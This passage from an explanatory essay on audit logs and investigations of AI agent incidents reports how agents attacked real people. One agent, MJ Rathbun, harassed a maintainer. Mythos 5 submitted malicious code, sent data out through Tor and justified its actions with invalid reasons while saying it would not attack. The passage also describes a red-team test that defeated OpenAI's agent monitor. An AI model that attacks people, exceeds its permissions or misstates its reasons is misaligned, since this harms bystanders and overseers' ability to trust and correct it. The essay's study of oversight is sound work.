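When people ask an agent why it did something, it usually answers. After the attack on Shambaugh, the agent MJ Rathbun posted a comment saying both that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh sensibly thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

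AISI's investigation of its own incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), tested the problem more carefully. The researchers cut off the saved transcript of the most serious run just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They summarised the agent's work up to that point and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could do no harm, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

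As the researchers added facts, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. Anyone relying on its answers would have badly misjudged what it would do. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

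A model's written reasoning still has some value. The Record reports that Anthropic's research often found such reasoning inaccurate, but that later work by METR suggests it can be highly informative anyway. In the AISI experiments, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the models attacked, which an investigator would want to know. The danger is accepting the reasoning as an excuse. After an earlier incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

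AISI discovered its incident when its security software detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The software's record did not depend on anything the agent wrote. Such records may become more important. AISI warned on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

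Network records could not have shown why Mythos 5 attacked. AISI could study that because it had a full transcript and could run the same model again. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators need both, as well as interviews with staff. A retailer would find these hard to get, especially after the developer had replaced the model.

### Who reads the logs, and who can act on them

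Nobody at AISI was watching the agents while they worked. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but general network monitoring raised the alert only on 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Because they had the power to stop the tests, they ended every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A parallel review, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found misconduct by Mythos 5 in nine of the model's 43 runs, which is consistent with AISI's count. AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK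 cyber test*.

Shambaugh could study MJ Rathbun's public activity in detail but could only ask its deployer to shut it down. GitHub could have blocked the account but didn't have the deployer's messages. The deployer had the messages and could have stopped the agent, but left it running for six days after the attack.

The amount of material is another obstacle. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January break-in. The company found that set only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

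AI systems do most of the reading of audit logs, and people have to decide how far to trust them. METR's investigators say they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

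These searches still found things that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the January break-in was discovered partly because outsiders had asked for transcripts. The three organisations are unusually well equipped, with large technical staffs and cheap access to the best models. A retailer is unlikely to have even one person who checks its agents' logs before something goes wrong.

### Records in the hands of an interested party

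Whoever keeps a log can usually decide who sees it. Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their internal records, but on terms the companies largely set.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, but the company can require them to leave certain sensitive findings out of their reports. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants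 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is, but they have to trust METR about what it showed, which is still much better than having to trust Anthropic.

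METR had worked on similar terms at OpenAI that summer. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded its own handling of the incident from the scope. It responded to criticism by inviting the team back twice and supplying a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

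METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this influenced some of their judgment calls, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this worry because it has the legal power to investigate crashes without an invitation.

AISI had a conflict of interest too, since it was investigating a failure of its own test. It dealt with this reasonably well by sharing the transcripts with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis, and with METR for an independent review. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its model, so METR's review should be the more useful check.

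### Privacy and cost

Logs can contain sensitive information, which is a good reason to limit who can read them. A complete log of the research leader's email agent would contain her students' messages, including anything they told her in confidence. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers read the unredacted transcripts of the July incident and gave a larger group a version with sensitive details removed.

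Registries raise similar problems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and the people who use them. Publishing users' names can also invite harassment. Shambaugh found clues to where MJ Rathbun's deployer lived but did not publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. A registry could release names only to a court, or to a platform investigating serious harm. That would protect most users, but a victim like Shambaugh would need the court's or platform's help to learn who had harmed him.

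Storing text costs little compared with reading it, but every stored message is something a thief could steal, so a company has more to lose the longer it keeps its logs. The retailer could reasonably keep records of bank changes for years and delete records of the agent's routine address corrections after a few months. It can't know in advance, though, which records will matter for incidents nobody has imagined.

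### When the log is mainly evidence against the supervisor

Better records could even make things worse for the retailer's employee. Suppose the log shows that she started the agent at 5:40 p.m., gave it a one-line instruction and went home. Each entry is accurate and the hash chain is intact. If the log omits the IT department's decision to let agents edit bank details, which she could not control, it will document only her part in the failure.

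Approvals carry the same risk unless the log also records the circumstances, such as what the prompt displayed and how many other prompts she had answered that day. These records would also let the retailer monitor her closely, which she might reasonably resent, so the retailer should limit who can see them and for what purpose.

Logs can trace a failure to managers' decisions as well as to the actions of their staff. AISI's report on its July incident attributes the failure partly to misconfigured tasks, missing real-time monitoring, and a decision to allow internet access, which the institute was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It blames no individual member of staff. AISI was willing to publish findings that embarrassed it, but an employee who wants to contest a written warning may first have to persuade her employer to show her the log.
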